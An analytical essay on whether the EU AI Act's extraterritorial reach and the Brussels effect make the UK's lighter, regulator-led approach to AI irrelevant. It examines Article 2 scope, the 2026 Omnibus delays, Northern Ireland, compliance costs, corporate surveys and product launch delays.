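# Will the EU AI Act's Brussels effect make UK divergence moot?

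## The Brussels effect and the EU and UK approaches to AI

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU because companies want access to its market. The name comes from *The Brussels Effect* (2012), by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford argued that the EU sets the rules for much of world commerce without treaties or threats, because few large firms can afford to give up its customers. In 2024 the EU passed the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has no such law and relies on existing regulators and statutes. Some observers conclude that UK divergence is moot because firms in Britain will follow EU rules whatever Parliament does.

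Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) made an early academic version of the claim in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*. They warned that EU policies, or joint EU-US ones, could leave Britain's more permissive regime "effectively obsolete for several types of AI". But the US government now pushes back when the EU tries to enforce its digital laws, as Crum (2025) observes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, so the claim has to rest on the EU alone. Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, made a narrower version of it in *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large*, published just after Labour took office in 2024. He expected that many British AI firms would have to follow the Act anyway. He also raised the question of whether Britain needs its own rules for the most advanced models if their developers apply EU rules worldwide.

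Whether the Brussels effect makes UK divergence moot matters to British ministers, companies and people assessed by AI systems. According to City AM's *Starmer's Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation*, members of Keir Starmer's government feared that closer alignment with the EU would cost Britain its lighter approach to AI and the investment that came with it. If companies follow EU rules in Britain anyway, that lighter approach is worth little. Christian May (2026), in *The EU has regulated itself out of the AI race*, took the opposite view, that Brexit had freed Britain from Europe's "safety first" instincts. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, warned that too much divergence could raise costs for companies that work under several rulebooks. A job applicant in Leeds would gain EU safeguards without a vote in Westminster if software makers applied them everywhere,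 but would otherwise depend on British law alone.

### Bradford's five conditions

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the article, sets out five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet before its rules become global.

1. A large market. The more a firm sells there relative to its other markets, the more it stands to lose. An EU directive on scrapped cars changed the conduct of Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sold heavily in Europe, and did almost nothing to American ones, which did not.
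2. Regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise to write rules and the power to punish or exclude firms that break them. The Commission, the EU's executive, showed it with record fines on Microsoft and Intel.
3. A preference for strict rules, since a lax rule gives nobody a reason to adjust. EU regulators may act on reasonable grounds for concern before anyone has quantified a risk (the precautionary principle), while American agencies must first show that the risk is unreasonable.
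4. Inelastic targets, meaning targets that cannot move away. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the rules. Capital may not: an EU tax on financial transactions could send trading to other financial centres.
5. Non-divisibility. The firm cannot split its product or conduct by market, or finds that splitting costs more than it saves. Dow, the American chemicals company, announced that all its production would meet REACH, the EU's chemicals law, wherever it was sold.

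Of Bradford's five conditions, non-divisibility matters most to an argument about Britain. Bradford says explicitly that the other four only let the EU regulate foreign firms when they sell into its market. The Brussels effect proper begins when an exporter that has changed its product for Europe decides to sell the changed product everywhere.

Several obstacles can stop a company from splitting its operations by market. Some are legal. When the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal collapsed worldwide, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in only one country. Others are technical, as when Google could not easily separate its European data collection from the rest. Often the obstacle is cost, since one production line is cheaper than two. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*,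 Bradford (2021) added reputation, because a firm may not want to tell some customers that it protects them less well than it protects Europeans.

The Brussels effect fails where companies can cheaply treat markets differently. Film distributors used region codes to sell different DVDs in different regions, and a multinational can give European holidays only to its European staff. Technical obstacles to this can also diminish, since, as Bradford noted, a rule that is hard to confine to Europe gives firms a reason to invent ways of confining it. That matters for software, which developers can often configure by country.

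In what Bradford calls the de facto Brussels effect, companies voluntarily apply EU rules in other markets. This often leads to the de jure effect, in which other governments adopt EU-style laws. Exporters that have already paid to meet the EU standard lobby their own governments for the same rule, so that their domestic competitors must pay too. Governments may also copy EU law because it is a detailed, ready-made template.

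At most, the Brussels effect could make UK divergence irrelevant where British rules are laxer than the EU's, because a product that satisfies the stricter of two rules usually satisfies both. If a British rule were stricter than the EU's, firms selling in the UK would still have to meet it, and a firm that could not split its product might end up following the toughest parts of both systems.

The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf complains that people use "the Brussels effect" loosely for quite different things. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four:

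- EU law that applies directly to firms outside the EU;
- foreign legislatures that copy EU law;
- companies that extend EU rules to their global operations by choice;
- EU rules that find their way into international agreements and technical standards.

A London company that sells CV-screening software to an employer in Dublin must comply with EU law or leave the EU market. If it keeps the EU safeguards when it sells the same software to an employer in Leeds, it does so because a second version is not worth the trouble, and it could remove them later. Only the Leeds sale is an instance of the de facto effect. Counting the Dublin sale as well overstates the effect, since any law with foreign reach would produce that result.

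### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and bans practices in the highest risk category. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.

High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, or because it is a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, that EU safety law already regulates. The provider, the firm that develops the system or supplies it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of the data, run a quality management system, assess the system's conformity before sale and monitor it afterwards. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, has lighter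 duties.

The tier below these carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine and marking AI-generated content. Most AI falls into none of these categories, and the Act leaves it alone.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, which firms can build into many products, including chatbots. Developers must document how these models work. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks and secure the models against attack. Only the Commission enforces this chapter.

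The start dates below follow the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Examples | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Added ban | "Nudification" apps, child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Models behind chatbots | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later |
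| Transparency duties and most other rules | Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, with four extra months for marking by systems already on sale |
| High-risk: listed uses | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: regulated products | AI in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the two high-risk dates, by sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve for the regulated products. EU legislators explained in the recitals that the technical standards for compliance and the national supervisory authorities were late, and that keeping the old dates would have made compliance much more expensive.

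Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the Omnibus. The European Parliament briefing gives 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, which publishes EU law, dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The Omnibus was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

Legislators also changed some of the substance. They added the ninth ban, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime and into machinery law. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had mainly gained time. The text largely supports her view, since the core duties on listed uses survive and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law.

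Delay weakens the Brussels effect. As of December 2026, the EU's high-risk duties do not yet apply to providers of hiring software, so a firm that already follows them in Britain is doing so because it expects them to take effect. The EU has also confirmed a grace period that weakens the effect further. A provider that has lawfully placed even one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the rules start may keep selling the same model without new obligations as long as its design stays unchanged. The delay in setting up national authorities is also a weakness in regulatory capacity, which Bradford considers a necessary condition for the Brussels effect.

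Scholars also dispute whether the AI Act will influence other countries' laws as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did. Bradford suggested in a 2023 book that the Brussels effect could extend to AI next. Crum points out that Bradford wrote before the EU had settled the Act's final text, and doubts that it will repeat the GDPR's success. Privacy was a familiar problem with existing law to build on, whereas regulators everywhere are still guessing at the risks of AI. The AI market may not concentrate in a few giants as the internet did. Much of the Act also prescribes procedures but leaves their content open, so other countries have less of a finished standard to copy. Crum expects regulators to borrow from one another piecemeal. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, a post on the Network Law Review, likewise predicts only limited EU influence. Both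 predictions concern what governments will copy more than what a British software firm will do with its product.

### The British approach

Britain has no single AI statute and regulates AI through other laws, most of which do not mention it. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety among the areas of law that apply. The government chose this approach in 2018 and developed it in a March 2023 white paper, which gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Roberts and colleagues stress that the principles had no statutory force and gave regulators no new powers.

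Each UK regulator extends its existing rules to cover AI. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Financial Conduct Authority sees no need for an AI rulebook at this stage and relies on its general duties on consumer protection, senior managers' responsibility and operational resilience. EU law treats CV-screening tools as high-risk, while Britain regulates them through equality and data protection law and requires no AI-specific assessment before sale.

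This may change. A government spokesperson told Business Quarter in September 2026 that nobody should assume the existing framework will always be enough, and in October ministers proposed powers over AI companies in a cyber security bill (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) puts international agreement ahead of any dedicated British law.

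### Three questions in one word

"Moot" runs together three questions, and the same firm can get a different answer to each.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers many British firms that supply the EU market, and the UK Parliament cannot exempt them. They must therefore comply in their EU business, but this does not by itself determine what they sell in the UK.

Parliament has not copied the AI Act, so UK and EU rules can diverge. Forecasts differ on when firms will follow the EU rules where no law requires it. The Centre for European Reform expected a strong effect for general-purpose models, because their developers want to use one model everywhere, and a weaker one for particular uses of AI, which firms can adapt country by country. Roberts and colleagues expected the effect to extend to high-risk systems on internationally connected platforms and to AI inside mass-produced goods, but to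 be weaker for light duties such as chatbot disclosure.

The Act states its duties in general terms, so European standards bodies are writing technical specifications that engineers can test against. The British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body, belongs to these bodies and publishes European standards as British ones. A firm with no customers in the EU could therefore end up building to a European specification because it is also the British one, without deciding to follow EU law.

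## Which UK firms the AI Act binds and what it leaves to UK law

Whether the AI Act binds a British company depends mainly on where its AI, or the output of that AI, ends up. Article 2 sets out who must comply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the text after the July 2026 changes. Three groups in Article 2 matter most to British firms:

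- providers that place an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service there, wherever they are based;
- deployers in the EU;
- providers and deployers outside the EU, if people use the output of their system in the EU.

"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time. The definitions in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* include free as well as paid supply, so a free app for French users counts. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use in the EU, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use. Article 2 also covers importers and distributors, and manufacturers that sell an AI system with their product under their own name.

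### The output test

A British firm with nothing on the EU market can still fall under the Act if the output of its AI system "is used in the Union". The reason is in the Act's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles but not to override them. Recital 22 describes an EU company that hires a firm abroad to do work using an AI system that would count as high-risk. The EU company sends data, and the foreign firm runs the system on its own premises and sends back only the result. Without the output test, a German employer could avoid the Act by having a firm in Leeds rank its job applicants.

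It is unclear how far the test reaches. Article 2 covers output that "is used" in the EU, but the recital says "intended to be used". Suppose a London firm writes an AI-assisted report for a client in Birmingham, and the client forwards it to its Milan office. The article's wording covers the London firm, but the recital's does not, because the firm never meant the report for Italy. The recital's version is more workable, since otherwise a firm would be responsible for whatever its customers did with its work. But the article is the binding text, and the Act defines neither "output" nor "use". A cautious firm would state in its contracts where clients may use the results.

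A company becomes a provider by placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and the Act defines both as events in the EU. On a literal reading, a Leeds firm that builds a system and runs it only in Leeds is not a provider, so the output test could not cover it as one. Recital 22 shows that legislators meant to cover such firms, and a court would probably follow that intention. The firm would be a deployer in any case, because the definition of a deployer has no such territorial limit.

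### Exclusions and existing systems

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, to systems built solely for scientific research, or to people who use AI in their private lives. Developers do not have to comply while testing a system in the laboratory before sale. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. The Act also exempts British police and courts when they work with EU counterparts under an international agreement with adequate safeguards.

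Systems already on sale get extra time to comply. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. The grace period for existing high-risk systems has no end date for private customers, but it ends on 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A British company that supplies such systems to Irish hospitals therefore has until 2030, while one that supplies Irish recruiters may have no deadline.

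### Four British firms

A London firm that sells CV-screening software to a Dublin employer is a provider placing a high-risk system on the EU market. From 2 December 2027 it must have risk and quality controls, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, register the system in an EU database and report serious incidents. Before selling, it must also appoint in writing an EU-based representative, who keeps the documents for ten years and deals with the authorities. The Dublin employer has its own duties as deployer, such as telling applicants that it is using the system.

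Some rules already apply to the London firm. It cannot sell a feature that reads candidates' emotions in video interviews. If its software includes a chatbot for applicants, the firm has had to make sure since August 2026 that applicants know they are dealing with a machine. It must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty the European Union softened in the Omnibus after businesses complained about the burden. In Dublin, the firm may also face Irish rules that go beyond the Act, because Article 2 lets member states pass laws that protect workers better.

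A UK lender that scores only UK borrowers is outside the Act. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, but the lender sells nothing in the EU and uses the scores in the UK. The Financial Conduct Authority regulates it, and UK data protection, equality and consumer law apply. It is less certain whether the Act applies if a borrower lives in Spain. The lender still uses the score in London, but its decision affects someone in the EU, and protecting people in the EU is one of the aims in recital 22. If the lender sold its loans to a Frankfurt fund and passed on the scores, the Act would probably apply, because the fund would be using those scores in the EU.

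A Leeds consultancy that sends AI-produced analysis to a German client comes under the output test as a deployer, but the Act may require little of it. If it uses a chatbot to summarise the German furniture market, the high-risk rules do not apply. The bans and the light duty on staff training have applied since February 2025. The consultancy does not have to label a private report to a client, but since August 2026 it has had to label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it.

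If the consultancy ranks the client's job applicants, its work matches the example in recital 22. From 2 December 2027, the consultancy must follow the tool's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. If the consultancy built the tool, it would probably have a provider's duties too.

A UK start-up that adapts a general-purpose model for British customers is outside the Act as long as those customers do not use the adapted model's output in the EU. If the original model's developer sells in the EU, it must give technical information to companies that build on the model. *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026) encourages British businesses to ask for this information. A start-up with no EU business may have no legal right to it, but the developer has to prepare it anyway.

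If the start-up began selling in the EU, it would become the provider of its own AI system, with duties that depend on how the system is used. It could also become the provider of a general-purpose model it had modified, and the duties on providers of those models already apply. Under Commission guidance from 2025, this usually happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few start-ups will use close to that much to modify a leading model.

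Heaton, who advises businesses in Sheffield, thinks the Act imposes "almost nothing" directly on small UK firms. That is plausible for firms that only use AI at home, but it is an adviser's judgement, and testing it would require figures on which firms sell AI into the EU. Even a good count of exporters would miss some firms the Act covers, such as the Leeds consultancy, which exports advice and would probably not appear in a survey of AI companies.

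### Enforcement against firms in Britain

National authorities in each EU country enforce most of the Act. The maximum fines are:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice;
- €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and transparency;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information.

The cap is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. A British start-up with a turnover of €4 million therefore risks a fine of at most €120,000 for breaching the high-risk rules. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. Heaton reports that the Commission took its first formal step in late August 2026, when it asked several developers about security, outside evaluations and how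 they monitor models after release.

EU authorities have considerable power over a British firm that has no office in the EU but wants to keep its customers there. They can demand documents from the firm's representative and order the firm to correct a system. If it refuses, they can prohibit the system or have it withdrawn from the EU market. They can also act against importers, distributors and deployers in the EU. If a Dublin employer has to stop using the firm's tool, for example, the firm will soon lose that revenue.

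Collecting a fine in Britain is harder. English courts have long refused to enforce the penal and other public-law claims of foreign states, and the Hague convention on foreign judgments, in force in Britain since 2025, excludes administrative matters. EU privacy regulators had a similar problem with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company without an office in the EU. Earlier fines elsewhere in Europe had not changed its conduct by 2024, when the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million and considered holding its directors personally liable. Clearview called the decision unenforceable.

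Enforcement is probably weakest under the output test. The Leeds consultancy has no product for the authorities to withdraw. It may not need a representative either, since that duty applies to providers that make high-risk systems or general-purpose models available on the EU market. The German client is more likely to press the consultancy to comply, and can protect itself by writing the Act's requirements into the contract.

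### Northern Ireland

Some of the Act is now law in Northern Ireland. Under the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps the Irish land border open after Brexit, Northern Ireland follows many EU rules on goods. A wholly new EU law is added to those rules only if the UK and the EU agree in a joint committee. They agreed to add one on AI on 10 November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026). The formal decision, published as the Cabinet Office's *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026), adds a new EU act to Annex 2 of the Framework, which lists the EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland.

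EU governments had approved a draft in April 2025, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025). The draft covered the Act only where it sets conditions for placing products on the market, or for putting them into service where that affects the free movement of products. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2025), also expected the Act to apply "to a limited extent".

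Under the draft, a company selling an AI-equipped medical device in Belfast would have to meet the EU's requirements even if it had no customers in the Republic. It is less clear whether a Belfast employer that screens CVs with AI would be bound, because its duties as a deployer are not conditions for selling a product, and lawyers could dispute whether online software is a "product" in this sense.

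Other AI rules reached Northern Ireland without a joint decision, because they amended EU laws already on the list. These include parts of the Act on vehicles, marine equipment and railways, and the Omnibus's article on machinery. The Northern Ireland Assembly's Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee examined the machinery article in its *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), to consider whether there were grounds for the Stormont Brake, a procedure by which 30 Assembly members can ask London to block an updated EU rule. The committee, whose online survey received no responses, found that the article changed existing law too little to qualify and would have no significant lasting impact on everyday life.

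Under the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, a UK minister normally needs the Assembly's approval, with support from both unionists and nationalists, before agreeing to a new EU law such as the AI Act. The Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee describes two exceptions: exceptional circumstances, and a law that would not create a new regulatory border between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. When the co-chairs announced the November decision, they did not explain which route the UK had taken. If ministers relied on the second exception, they accepted something close to the argument that UK divergence is moot, namely that the lack of a British AI Act makes little difference to trade in these products.

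In *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK* (Irish Legal News), the lawyer Barry Scannell said that extending the Act to Northern Ireland was commercially "arguably more symbolic than strictly necessary", since companies selling into the EU already had to comply. That is true of exporters, but a firm in Belfast or Birmingham that sells AI products in Northern Ireland and not in the EU gains new obligations.

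### What UK law still decides

In Great Britain, Parliament keeps control of purely domestic AI, including most of the British state's own use of it. A prison in Durham that profiles inmates and a police force that scans faces in Cardiff are outside the EU and normally use the results in Britain, so the people affected have to rely on British law.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that British law poorly protects people affected by AI. The committee of MPs and peers heard evidence of prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and of software that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It called the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. It also objected that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use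 their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks.

The committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. According to Business Quarter, the bill would create a single independent oversight body, require due diligence from companies and add protections for high-risk uses. Such a law would matter most to organisations the EU cannot reach, such as the UK lender and the Durham prison. Business Quarter reports that the government replied on 20 November by stressing the continuing role of existing regulators. Narayan had already said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

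UK law can also be stricter than EU law, as it already is on copyright. British law generally requires permission to copy protected works to train a commercial model, while EU law allows the copying unless the owner has opted out. A developer that satisfies the EU rule may therefore still infringe copyright in Britain, so the Brussels effect has not displaced the British rule. But developers can avoid that rule by training elsewhere. Breese recounts that Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK.

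The government's October 2026 clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be harder to avoid by moving abroad. By Smith's account, it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, order them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The power would apply to developers through their British customers, since a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith, who opposes the clause, complains that the government added it at the last stage for substantial amendments, and warns that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. A developer that had satisfied the Commission could still face separate British tests. But the clause as Smith describes it concerns the security of important services, and would do little for people refused a loan or a job.

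Prime Minister Andy Burnham accepted on 30 November that the bill did not fully address the wider problems of AI. According to Business Quarter, he told a parliamentary committee that agreement on international principles should come before further national legislation. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would commit the G20 countries to human oversight of AI, disclosure by developers, independent evaluation of risks and beneficial uses. Burnham conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner, but he set no timetable for a British AI bill. He wants agreement on the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, a few weeks before the EU's duties on hiring and credit-scoring systems take effect.

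## Whether firms apply EU rules to products sold in Britain

A British company that has adapted its product for EU customers can sell the same version at home or keep a separate British one. UK law usually leaves that choice to the company. A separate version makes sense only if the extra profit it brings exceeds the cost of building and maintaining it.

### The cost of a second version

Money a company has already spent on EU compliance does not affect whether it applies EU rules in Britain. Once it has tested its software and written the documentation for a customer in Dublin, it saves nothing by withholding the documents from a customer in Leeds. But some safeguards add a cost for each customer or decision, and the company can avoid that cost in Britain by leaving them out.

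Here is an example with invented numbers. The London firm that sells CV-screening software has spent £300,000 on testing and documentation for the EU. Its staff also review every rejection, at a cost of £2 each. The Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but not necessarily a review of every decision, so this firm has chosen an expensive way to comply. A British version without the reviews would cost £90,000 to build (£30,000 a year over three years) and £70,000 a year to maintain.

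| Invented annual figures | 20,000 British rejections | 100,000 British rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by dropping the reviews | £40,000 | £200,000 |
| Cost of a separate version | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Effect on profit | £60,000 loss | £100,000 gain |
| Firm's choice | One version | Two versions |

The firm breaks even at 50,000 rejections a year. The £300,000 does not appear in the table because the firm has spent it either way. If British employers would pay more for a tool with human review, the firm would have to subtract that extra income from what it saves by leaving review out.

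In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung analysed the choice this way while the Act was still a draft. They cited an estimate that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Since most of that cost does not depend on the number of customers, they thought companies would often use one system worldwide. They were less sure that companies would extend human oversight and monitoring after sale beyond the EU, because doing so might require more staff.

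They also considered how early in development the two versions would have to separate. If an EU rule requires changes to the training data, a company that wants a version without them must train and maintain a second model. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot can be added at the end, and a website can limit it to visitors with EU internet addresses. Tesla made a similarly late change when it used a software update to restrict its Autopilot driving system in Europe but not elsewhere.

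A company can make this choice separately for each requirement. The London firm could sell the same tested model in Leeds, with the same documentation and logs, and leave out only the human reviews. British job applicants would then get the safeguards that are cheap to extend but not the expensive human reviews, which may matter most to someone the software has wrongly rejected.

### Forecasts and what has happened since

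Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for medical devices, because manufacturers tend to make one device for the world market and might have to repeat costly clinical studies for a different version. They thought the effect less likely for government uses and for credit scoring, which national or regional companies usually carry out under local rules. In their summary they listed some worker-management systems among the likely cases, but they were less certain in their detailed analysis. Bad publicity about biased hiring tools might push companies towards the stricter rules, but companies might want different models for different countries, because the signs of a good employee vary between them.

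In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler of Brookings, an American think tank, was more doubtful about hiring software. He expected LinkedIn to apply EU rules widely, because its algorithms learn from one international network of users and are hard to separate by country. But a developer that builds a separate model for each employer would probably follow the Act only where it had to. It might keep logs everywhere, since they are cheap and useful, but drop human oversight and active quality management outside the EU. Engler noted that such developers already need different models for different languages. The language reason is weaker for a London firm, which can sell the same English-language tool in Leeds and Dublin.

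The forecasters agreed that a chatbot disclosure notice would be trivial to add, but disagreed about whether websites would show it outside the EU. Engler concluded that most websites would show it to everyone. Siegmann and Anderljung replied that a website could just as easily show it only to Europeans, so the practice would spread only if customers elsewhere came to expect it. The EU has required the notice since August 2026, but a British website that shows one may not be doing so because of EU law.

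The legal scholar Marco Almada has become more sceptical of a Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Almada and Radu expected the Act to produce one, but feared that it would spread a product-safety approach that protects fundamental rights poorly. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* (2025), Almada expected the Act to have only limited influence. He argued that it may not be stricter than other countries' rules on rights, so a company that complies with it may still have to do more elsewhere. In Britain, for instance, an EU-compliant hiring tool can still break equality law. He also warned that companies that found the EU rules too burdensome might lobby against them or adapt their products by country.

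Crum thinks the theory of experimentalist governance fits the Act better than the Brussels effect does. Under this theory, governments that face a shared and uncertain problem try their own solutions, watch one another's results and copy what works. No single government sets the rules for everyone, and the EU learns as much from other countries as they learn from it. Crum treats the two theories as points on a spectrum, so some companies could still adopt EU rules worldwide.

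Later events support parts of each forecast:

- The predictions about high-risk systems remain untested, because the EU has postponed those duties. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), the amendments followed "sustained industry pressure". That supports Almada's warning about lobbying.
- The EU revised its own law before the main duties had started, which is closer to Crum's picture of trial and error than to a finished global standard.
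- Siegmann and Anderljung correctly foresaw that legislators might add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's first draft did not contain.
- The final Act kept a provision that they thought could weaken the de facto effect: training data must suit the place where a high-risk system will be used. If EU authorities read this strictly, a company may need separate EU data, and then a separate British version costs little more.

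### Companies that cite the Act

The most direct evidence on corporate behaviour is a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of AI governance at 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13% had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies that cited it were headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation called this a Brussels effect that was "not yet broad-based" but visible.

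European companies from outside the EU, mainly British, Swiss and Norwegian, made up about 24% of the non-EU group. The percentages imply small numbers:

- 2,973 × 13% ≈ 386 companies with a framework;
- 386 × 53% ≈ 205 that cite the Act;
- 205 × 47% ≈ 96 of those based outside the EU;
- 96 × 24% ≈ 23 of those based in Britain, Switzerland, Norway and other non-EU European countries.

About two dozen companies in several countries are too few to show what British businesses do. Calculating a British rate would also require the number of British companies among the 2,973.

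Hajdari writes that nearly half the companies that cite the Act have "no legal obligation to follow it". The location of their headquarters does not establish this, because the Act also binds companies outside the EU, as she notes later. A British bank with customers in Frankfurt may cite the Act because it has to comply there. The Foundation's figures do not make Greenleaf's distinction between direct legal reach and voluntary adoption.

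Citing a law also doesn't mean complying with it. A company might mention the Act as a business risk, or tell its customers that they are responsible for compliance. The Foundation's data come from public disclosures and survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, so they are self-reported. Only 12.4% of the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Thomson Reuters' summary of the same dataset reports that 72% of companies carried out no AI impact assessments.

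*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found a similar gap between statements and practice among developers. The study searched more than 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Only 1,394 pages, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Most of those stated who was responsible for compliance but not how anyone achieved it. Developers can comply without naming the law, so the count does not measure compliance, but it gives little sign that the Act has changed everyday practice.

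*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an article in The Brussels Times, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the Foundation's study. It argues that companies may find separate governance systems too complex and risky to run. That is plausible for risk management, where one process can cover many markets. But the article also acknowledges that American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

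### Product launches in Britain and the EU

Companies can separate the British market from the EU, and sometimes release new AI products in one before the other. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. That is about 41 and 26 releases, so at least 15 or so reached Britain on time but not the EU.

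Companies have sometimes treated Britain and the EU alike. OpenAI launched Sora, its video generator, in the United States in December 2024 but did not release it in Britain or the EU until the end of February 2025. Meanwhile, online guides showed Europeans how to get round the restrictions (Fortune, 2025).

In other cases Britain got the product first:

- Anthropic released its Claude 3 Opus chatbot in the EU 71 days late in 2024, when it was the highest-ranked model. Britain had no such delay. Software developers in the EU could use the model from the start, so Anthropic separated the markets for one way of using it and not for another.
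- British iPhone owners had access to Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, by December 2024, while those in the EU waited until spring 2025. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. An EU member of The App Association, an industry group, complained that such tools often arrive there as "late and degraded versions".
- Meta withheld a model that could handle images, audio and video from the EU in 2024, and sold smart glasses there without AI features, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, also excluded people and companies based in the EU, but not those in Britain.

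The AI Act seems to have played little part in these delays. GovAI counted 68 delays and refusals across the two markets and attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main barrier, particularly for training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays or refusals. Its data end before the Commission could impose fines, so the Act could still cause delays in future.

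Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, because Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit. GovAI attributes the larger number of EU delays to tougher enforcement and to regulators who took longer to explain how the rules apply to language models. British regulators can therefore create a real difference between what people can buy in Britain and in the EU without a new law from Parliament.

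Delays are weaker evidence about whether companies will keep two versions for years, because a company that launches late in the EU may then sell the same product in both markets. Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies delayed no public release in either market. GovAI now thinks American national security controls may be a greater obstacle, after they led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

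### General-purpose models

Developers have stronger reasons to keep one version of a general-purpose model than of a hiring tool. Training a leading model is very expensive, so developers want to spread the cost over as many users as possible. If an EU rule affects how a model is trained, a separate British model would rarely be worthwhile.

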